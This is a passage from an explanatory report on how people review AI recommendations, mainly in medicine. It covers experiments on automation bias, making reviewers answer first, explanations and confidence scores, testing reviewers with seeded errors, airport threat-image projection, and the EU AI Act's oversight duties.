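If doctors do lose skill, a hospital could easily overlook it, because the AI would find many of the polyps they no longer notice. The loss would matter when the AI missed a polyp or was out of service. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that researchers had seldom discussed deskilling and had not systematically evaluated it in prospective studies. Regular work without the AI might preserve the skill, but how much doctors would need is unknown.

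## Which changes to the review process help?

An organisation can also change how reviewers work by hiding the machine's answer until they have given their own, making recommendations easier to reject, warning them about doubtful cases, or adding explanations and confidence scores. In a recent trial, doctors who gave their own answer first caught no more errors than doctors who didn't, although researchers often recommend this approach. Warnings on individual cases look more promising, but the evidence comes from a single trial.

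### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes reviewers think before they can follow the machine's recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people before they act on a first impression. For a head scan, the software could hide the haemorrhage detector's highlight until the radiologist has recorded her own reading. She would have to search the whole scan herself, and if the detector disagreed, she would have her own reading to compare with its result.

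Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of this with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion and a short explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing steps: answering first, waiting 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicking a button to see it.

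| Workers who found the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%, but people without AI did much better on the same meals.

Forcing also raised overall accuracy by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised the average by almost five. The shortfall implies that workers with a forcing step made less use of good advice, scoring about five points lower when the AI was right.

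The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised how often they correctly chose both the ingredient and its best replacement from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

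Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

### Does it matter who answers first?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared the two orders by randomly assigning people to answer either before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the study, 623 members of the public judged whether skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin diseases. Each person saw 12 images. The AI was right on ten of them for the public and on nine or ten for the physicians. People who saw the suggestion first later reconsidered each image with it hidden.

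In a study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when its suggestion came first, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia University's DBMI, the lead author's department.

The preprint gives a weaker result. Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential laypeople by about eight percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, in those who also received a written explanation from a language model. Seeing the AI's answer first made no significant difference to final accuracy for either laypeople or physicians.

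The deferential label is also a poor measure for the physicians. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and each saw two or three cases where the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI would have about a 78% chance of getting two such cases wrong (0.885 × 0.885), and would then usually count as deferential.

The same low starting accuracy also weakens the study's conclusion that physicians resisted the AI's errors. Their accuracy barely changed when the advice was wrong, but few of their answers were correct to begin with, so wrong advice could not have lowered it much.

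### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether answering before seeing an AI's recommendation helps when the AI deteriorates. Their 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation, while the other half saw the recommendation before answering.

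The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had set its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a graph from a different recording, as a further sign that the system had broken down.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy in that block equals the share of errors caught. People who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

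The people who answered first had often classified the sound correctly and then changed their minds. Their initial, unaided answers did not get significantly worse during the experiment, but from the second block on, participants' final answers were less accurate than those initial answers.

The trial is weak evidence that answering first does harm. Scores in the last block varied so much between people that the 12.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. But answering first is unlikely to have had a large benefit in that block.

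Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had been getting worse. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said that it had become less reliable, including eight of the 24 who had answered first. Adjusting for work experience did not change the conclusions about accuracy.

### Why an answer of one's own may not be enough

Answering first shows a reviewer where she and the machine disagree, but not which of them is right. Take a physician who classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly, and assume that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's:

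| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per ten sounds | Disagreements where the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96%, as advertised | 2.2 | 86% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 0% |

If a reviewer believes the AI's advertised accuracy, she should usually defer to the AI when they disagree. Deferring becomes harmful once the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, but nobody has told her about the drop.

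A reviewer could notice that she disagrees with the system more often than before, but if she has been told the system is excellent, she may conclude that she is the one making mistakes. The participants who answered first lost confidence in their initial answers before they lost trust in the AI, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to question their own judgement instead of the system.

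Hospital software could count disagreements between doctors and the automated system more reliably than a busy doctor could, and a sudden increase would be a reason to investigate. This count works only if doctors record their own answers before seeing the system's. Recording answers first could therefore help a hospital detect a failing system, even if it does not help individual doctors catch errors.

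The type of error may also explain why forcing helped in Buçinca's experiment. When the simulated AI was wrong, it had overlooked an ingredient that was visible in the photograph, so workers could catch the mistake by looking again. But replaying an ambiguous heart sound doesn't make it clearer, so a physician may still be unable to tell whether the AI is wrong.

The benefit of answering first also depends on how accurate the AI is. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI in diagnosis, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they answered before seeing it and 75% without it. The difference between the two orders was not significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better than those who answered first. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians who relied on its answer were usually right.

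People who answer before seeing advice can still use it when it is good. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and then saw an AI's answer. They disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and switched to its answer in 395 of those (79%). Switching led to a correct diagnosis in 379 cases and a wrong one in 16. Professors switched in 66% of their disagreements, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%.

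These clinicians did less well when they rejected the AI's answer, reaching the right diagnosis in only 33 of 104 cases.

If reviewers often cannot tell whether they or the AI is right when they disagree, having them answer before they see its recommendation will not solve the problem, and dividing cases between people and AI may work better. Answering first takes more time, but it may still be worthwhile because it lets doctors keep practising their skills.

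### When rejecting takes more work

Accepting a recommendation may take one click, while rejecting it means typing a correction or giving a reason. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 online participants. Each participant checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Some only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right value. The researchers scored the last seven figures, of which four were wrong.

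People who had to enter a correction let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, perhaps because searching for the correct value sometimes showed them that the AI's figure was right.

Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues accounted for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics. A manager who looked only at accuracy would therefore miss that the extra work let more errors through. This would be even harder to notice in ordinary work, where errors are rarer and a lower catch rate barely affects accuracy.

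One solution is to require the same work whether reviewers agree or disagree with the AI, for example by asking them to enter the value themselves in both cases. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and a different group correct them.

A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect, though it may have been too small or too hard to win. Whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong also had no meaningful effect. Reichenbach's engineering students did become more careful after an early failure, but they had seen the repair fail, while Beck's participants had to notice the early errors for themselves.

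In the 2026 Harvard Data Science Review version of *Bias in the Loop*, participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. About 1,200 of them had completed a survey on AI and automation a week before the task. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Their higher accuracy may not carry over to a job where most recommendations are right, because false rejections would then have a larger effect on overall accuracy.

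Whether participants caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on how much work it took to correct. They caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. An easier form would do little to help someone who does not know those rules.

### Warnings on particular cases

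A warning during the review can draw reviewers' attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

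One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

The physicians with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial of physicians with AI training, errors in half of the recommendations lowered scores by 14 points. If the errors were equally harmful in both trials, the warnings prevented about half of the drop in scores, though the physicians in the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

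The trial's abstract reports one score for all six cases, so it does not show whether the warnings lowered scores on the three cases where the advice was right. If the warnings had no effect on those cases, they raised scores by about 15 points on each of the other three. If they made physicians doubt good advice and lose three points on each case where it was right, they must have raised scores by about 18 points on each of the others.

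The trial also cannot show which part of the warning worked. The general accuracy figure was the same for every case, so physicians could not use it to decide which recommendations to question. They could use the ratings for this, and the ratings may have worked more like a second opinion than a reminder to think.

Ratings from other models may be less useful in practice than in the study. The researchers planted the errors, and another model may detect a planted error more easily than one it would have made itself. If all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the physician would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than showing no rating.

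### When explanations only persuade

An explanation is supposed to help the reviewer judge whether the machine is right. But people may take a fluent explanation as evidence in itself. Xu and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the same AI's answer, and measured how much laypeople's accuracy changed after they saw it:

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
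| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Of the designs tested, the written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images, the explanations produced the largest average gain in accuracy, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the confidence score alone. A company that chose a design by average accuracy would therefore pick the one that made people worst at catching the AI's errors.

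In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. The language model supported the mistake with a standard sign of melanoma: "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Some harmless moles are also uneven, but a layperson might not know that. When dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor, people also followed written ones more readily than heat maps or similar images.

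The physicians showed no such pattern. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone. In the preprint, a prediction with a confidence score raised accuracy by 25.8 points on average and one with a written explanation by 17.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. Physicians who received written explanations were better at judging which of their answers were right.

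### When explanations help people check

An explanation is more useful if it makes the answer easy to verify. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

For the head scan, the tool could report the density of the bright patch. Calcium is usually much denser than fresh blood, so this measurement would help the radiologist tell them apart, and she could check it in seconds. A sentence such as "this appearance is typical of a haemorrhage" sounds more like an explanation but gives her nothing new to check.

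Step-by-step reasoning might help for the same reason, since a reviewer can look for the step that fails. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

| | Brief answer | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
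|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| How often radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step format helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but it did so only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a brief answer. Compared with the brief answer, GPT-4 was right in one more case when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists followed its correct diagnoses slightly more often.

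The result also weakened when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with lists and 89.6% with brief answers, and the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the model was right, still favoured the step-by-step format.

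The lists give clearer reason for caution. Doctors often consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but being given a list of five may make people feel that they have considered every possibility. They may then choose from the list even when the right diagnosis is missing. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in each format.

### Confidence scores

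A confidence score helps a reviewer only if it is lower when the recommendation is wrong. For example, if a tool made 10 errors in 100 recommendations and marked 20 of the 100 as uncertain, the reviewer would check those 20 carefully and glance at the rest.

| | Errors among the 20 marked uncertain | Errors among the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful scores | 8 | 2 |
| Uninformative scores | 2 | 8 |

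A reviewer with useful scores can concentrate on a fifth of the recommendations and still have a chance to catch most of the errors. If the scores are uninformative, she only glances at most of the errors and might have done better without scores.

In the experiments, showing people the AI's own confidence scores did not protect them from its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues showed one group a confidence figure whenever the simulated AI was uncertain, but this group did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. Laypeople in Xu's study lost almost 15 points because of wrong advice, even when they saw the AI's confidence.

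An overall accuracy figure has a different weakness, because it can become outdated without anyone noticing. The 96% in the heart-sound trial described the AI's past performance and did not show that the AI had begun to fail. Before relying on either kind of figure, a hospital would have to compare it with the tool's results on cases with known answers, including seeded errors.

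## How should reviewers be assigned, timed and tested?

The manager of a review team should first find out how many errors each reviewer catches. Years of service are a poor guide to this, as they were for the passport officers, and nobody can work it out from a log of approvals. The manager can then use the results to decide who reviews which items and how long to allow for each.

### Planting errors with known answers

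A hospital could test a radiologist with seeded errors by taking an old scan of a patient who turned out to have no bleed, putting the haemorrhage tool's highlight over a calcium deposit, and adding the scan to her list. If she reports a haemorrhage, she has missed the error. The software should then alert her to the mistake and must stop the false report from reaching anyone who might act on it.

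A reviewer's test score depends on which errors the hospital plants. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of typing errors but only 31% of errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. On a test with four typing errors for every rule error, they would score about 72%. If the machine's real errors included four rule errors for every typing error, they would catch only about 41%.

The best test cases are therefore the machine's past mistakes, including problems it failed to flag, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. But a hospital knows only about the mistakes that somebody eventually noticed, so its collection will contain too few of the kind that everybody misses.

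In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI systems that write and check software, Ghanem (2026) proposes a measure that can reveal this problem. It divides a checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on errors from another source. Suppose follow-up scans show that a radiologist missed 50% of the detector's errors but only 20% of the seeded ones. The ratio is 2.5, so the test makes her look much better at catching the detector's errors than she is. Ghanem also recommends keeping the test items confidential and changing them regularly.

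A test for reviewers needs to include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on a test that contained only errors. For example, a team might receive 400 yes-or-no recommendations a day, of which 20 are wrong. If the team catches 10 errors but rejects 3% of the 380 correct recommendations, it adds about 11 new errors, and the final answers are slightly less accurate than the machine's.

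### How many seeded errors are enough?

A short test can easily mislead. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, her score is 60%, but the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. To compare two groups with catch rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, whose average is *p̄*, the standard formula for the number of seeded errors each group needs is:

*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

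The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

| Difference to detect | Test items per group |
|---|---|
| Catch rates of 60% and 80% | 82 seeded errors |
| Catch rates of 60% and 70% | 356 seeded errors |
| False rejection rates of 2% and 5% | 588 correct recommendations |

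Small differences in false rejections take the most items to detect.

The formula treats every answer as independent. If a group of two reviewers supplies the 82 answers, one careless person can lower the group's score, and the result is weak evidence about other people with similar experience. Using more reviewers, with fewer items each, would give better evidence about a group.

If seeded errors make up 3% of a team's 400 daily items, six reviewers will see about two each per day, so gathering 82 answers from one reviewer would take 41 working days. A separate test would be quicker, but reviewers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

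### Fake threats at airport security

Airports have long tested their staff in this way. Threat image projection inserts X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. When a security officer, or screener, presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image.

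*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The researchers first calculated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is a common minimum for a first indication or for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

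| Reliability | Fake threats per screener, first half-year | Last half-year | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

By the last half-year, 82% of screeners had not seen enough fake threats for their detection rates to have a reliability of 0.8. The required number had doubled because the average detection rate had risen to over 90%, which left little room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have begun to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

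The scores also predicted how well screeners found real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of the items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher than another on fake threats had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding an item, which is the difference between finding 79% of items and finding about 85%. The scores are useful for comparing screeners, but they probably overstate the share of real threats a screener would detect, because detection rates were lower in the covert tests.

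One reason is that some fake threats look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners images that included 600 bags or trays with a projected threat. In about one in six of these 600, the threat had an odd position, such as a bomb lying at an angle when a laptop and belt were aligned with the tray. Poor alignment made threats easier to find, but the overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without the poorly aligned threats, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. They recommend projecting threats into moderately cluttered bags, where the problem is less common. A hospital could ask radiologists whether they can tell its seeded highlights from the tool's real ones.

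The airport evidence has a more serious limitation for anyone testing reviewers, because the X-ray machines in Buser's study had no automated explosive detection and the screeners searched without a recommendation. Their scores may not predict who would reject a machine's false alarm. The airport also had no usable figures on false rejections, because its system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners stopped in total, often for reasons such as large bottles of liquid.

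Seeded errors can also affect how people respond to real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake one. Covert tests with real objects help to prevent this. An earlier study of the same method, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommends pooling large amounts of data and allowing for the difficulty of each image before judging individual screeners.

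### Giving risky items to the best reviewers

Suppose the team with 400 recommendations a day consists of two experts and four novices. Each reviewer has 400 minutes a day for reviewing, so the team can spend six minutes on every item. According to the invented curves in the section on review time, an expert catches 82% of errors in six minutes and a novice catches 37%.

If the manager assigns items at random, the experts receive a third of them, which contain about 6.7 of the 20 errors. They catch 5.5 of those, and the novices catch 4.9 of the other 13.3, for a total of about 10. Suppose instead that a risk score can identify the third of the items that contains 70% of the errors. If the experts review that third, they catch 11.5 of its 14 errors, and the novices catch 2.2 of the other six. The team then catches about 14 errors in total without spending any extra time.

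| Assignment | Errors sent to the experts | Errors sent to the novices | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.7 | 13.3 | 10.4 |
| By a good risk score | 14 | 6 | 13.7 |
| By a misleading risk score | 4 | 16 | 9.2 |
| By a good score, but with one wrongly chosen expert | 14 | 6 | 11.2 |
| By a good score, but with three minutes per item for experts | 14 | 6 | 10.6 |

In the fourth row, the manager chose one of the two experts by length of service, but that person performs like a novice, and the real expert works among the novices. This single mistake loses most of the benefit of the risk score, which is a good reason to choose experts by their results on seeded errors.

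In the last row, the experts spend half of the day on other duties. The score still helps, since random assignment would catch only about nine errors here, but the team catches hardly more than it did with random assignment and unhurried experts. Sending the experts more items can also reduce the number of errors caught. If they received half of the items, containing 17 of the errors, they would have four minutes per item. The novices would have eight, but the team would catch 13.2 errors, slightly fewer than when the experts saw only 14 errors.

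A manager could easily mistake a useless risk score for a working one, because experts are better than novices at finding errors. Even with random assignment, the experts in this example find errors in 4.1% of their items and the novices in 1.8% of theirs. Anyone who judged the score by these figures would conclude that the items given to experts were more than twice as risky. To test the score properly, the experts also need to check a random sample of low-risk items.

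A low score may also make novices careless. If the score were useless but the novices trusted it and spent three minutes per item instead of six, the team would catch about eight errors. With a good score, each novice would see only one or two errors a day, compared with three or four under random assignment. Novices therefore need some risky items with feedback, as well as unaided practice, to become experts.

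### Showing reviewers where to look

A risk score identifies an item that deserves attention, but the reviewer still has to search it. In some states, experienced staff check caseworkers' decisions on SNAP, the US food assistance programme, before households receive any benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated adding specific AI warnings to a risk score. In the simulation, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with warnings.

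Much of that difference follows from the assumptions. The simulated reviewers took five minutes to check a warning. The warning was correct 80% of the time, and when it was, they corrected the error 80% of the time, making about 7.7 corrections an hour. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as the household's earnings, took ten minutes and succeeded half of the time if there was an error. Reviewers would therefore correct only three parts an hour even if every part contained an error. The advantage held under a wide range of other assumptions, but Chohlas-Wood notes that AI's ability to find these errors remains largely unproven.

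The simulated AI also could not detect errors that left no trace in the documents, such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. When a case had a warning, the simulated reviewers checked only that warning. Real reviewers who worked this way would make omission errors.

### Setting the time for each item

A manager can measure how much time reviewers need by giving the same people similar seeded errors with different time limits. If the catch rate rises steeply between four and eight minutes, four minutes is too short. If it hardly changes, the reviewers may lack the knowledge to recognise the remaining errors, and the extra time would be better spent on training or on other items.

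The time reviewers need also depends on what they have to check. Chohlas-Wood describes a US state where experienced caseworkers needed under five minutes to check the income in a benefit case. In timing exercises, a broader check took about seven and a half minutes. If the state had added the extra checks without allowing more time, its reviewers would have had to rush all the checks.

When workload rises, a team can look better because it catches more errors, even though it misses a larger share of them. Suppose the machine in the earlier example starts producing 800 recommendations a day, of which 40 are wrong. With random assignment and three minutes per item, the team catches about 14 errors a day instead of 10. But its catch rate falls from 52% to 35%, and missed errors rise from about 10 to 26 a day.

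Ghanem argues that an organisation should not count a reviewer's approval as oversight when the reviewer has too little time for a competent review. He proposes instead that the machine act alone within limits that a person has set, if its actions are easy to reverse, and that people audit a sample afterwards. He predicts that at high volumes this would catch more errors than having people approve every action, but he presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. His proposal would not suit the head scan, where a wrong treatment may be impossible to reverse.

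Long sessions are a separate problem from short reviews, because detection can decline during the day. Screeners at the airport in Buser's study usually moved to another position after about 20 minutes of examining X-ray images. The study did not test whether 20 minutes was the best interval, and a radiologist who needed 20 minutes for a single scan could not work in such short sessions.

### When does a second reviewer help?

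Two reviewers catch more errors than one if each notices some that the other misses. If a novice misses 63% of errors in six minutes, two such novices whose misses were unrelated would both miss 0.63 × 0.63 = 40% of them. Together they would catch 60%, compared with 37% for one.

But the second review doubles the time, and one novice with 12 minutes would catch 54% of errors. The pair's six-point advantage depends on the assumption that one novice can recognise some errors that the other can't. If both are unable to recognise the same 30% of errors, two novices with six minutes each also catch 54%. A second person with the same training may therefore add no more than a longer review would, while someone with different knowledge could add much more.

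In practice, people's misses are related because some errors are hard for everyone. Ghanem draws on a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed in 1985 to explain why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Applied to two reviewers, it gives:

chance that both miss = (first reviewer's miss rate × second reviewer's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 70%. The average miss rate is 40%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 16% of the errors. But both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, an average of 25%. The covariance is the difference, nine percentage points.

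This overlap can grow if both reviewers see the same recommendation first, because a persuasive machine answer on a hard case may mislead them in the same way. The second row below assumes that the recommendation raises each reviewer's miss rate on hard errors from 70% to 90% and leaves the rate on easy errors unchanged.

| | One reviewer catches | Two would catch if their misses were unrelated | Two actually catch |
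|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge before seeing the recommendation | 60% | 84% | 75% |
| Both see the recommendation first | 50% | 75% | 59% |

The second reviewer adds 15 points in the first row but only nine in the second. These figures are invented, and Ghanem's argument concerns one person and a machine. He predicts that a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first will be more likely to repeat its mistakes. If that is true of each reviewer, both will tend to make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested the part of the argument about difficulty, using 27 programs that people had written separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

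To get the most from a second reviewer, an organisation should therefore hide the machine's recommendation and the first reviewer's answer from them until they have made their own judgement. Answering before seeing the recommendation did not reliably help individual doctors in the experiments, but here its purpose is to keep the two reviewers' judgements separate.

The organisation also has to decide what happens when the reviewers disagree. If either can reject a recommendation, the pair catches more errors but also makes more false rejections. Two reviewers who each wrongly reject 3% of correct recommendations would together reject up to 6%, or about 23 of the 380 in the example. If both have to agree to reject a recommendation, the pair catches fewer errors than one reviewer would alone. A third person could settle the disagreements, which would add time only on those items.

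An AI model could do the second check, but it may share the first machine's weaknesses. Ghanem cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs written by different models often failed the same tests. A majority vote among five programs improved results by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been unrelated. A simple measurement may be more independent. For example, software that calculates the density of a bright patch on a scan does not learn from the same examples as the haemorrhage detector, although it can check only that property.

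### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the provider of a high-risk AI system and for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, the provider must supply the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, detect malfunctions, override its output and "remain aware" of automation bias.

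The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. It otherwise leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Reviewers need authority so that they can stop the errors they recognise.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late:

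| AI systems | Date on which Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and border control | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the high-risk systems intended for their use comply. The same regulation weakened a broader duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

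The Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by face recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum work. The rule still allows both people to see the system's proposed match before they examine the faces, so both could accept a wrong match.

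Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, a limit on false rejections or a minimum review time, and neither requires tests with seeded errors. A hospital could train its radiologists, warn them about automation bias and give them full authority to override the tool, and still not know whether they catch its errors. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but those logs do not record which recommendations were wrong.

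*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to enable awareness is also difficult to enforce. It argues that by focusing on providers, the Act neglects the system's design and the setting in which people use it, both of which can cause automation bias. For instance, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour.

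Technical standards could make the duties more specific. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk AI, which covers providers' quality management. The others are still in development, so a deployer preparing for 2027 has to decide for itself how to test its reviewers' competence.
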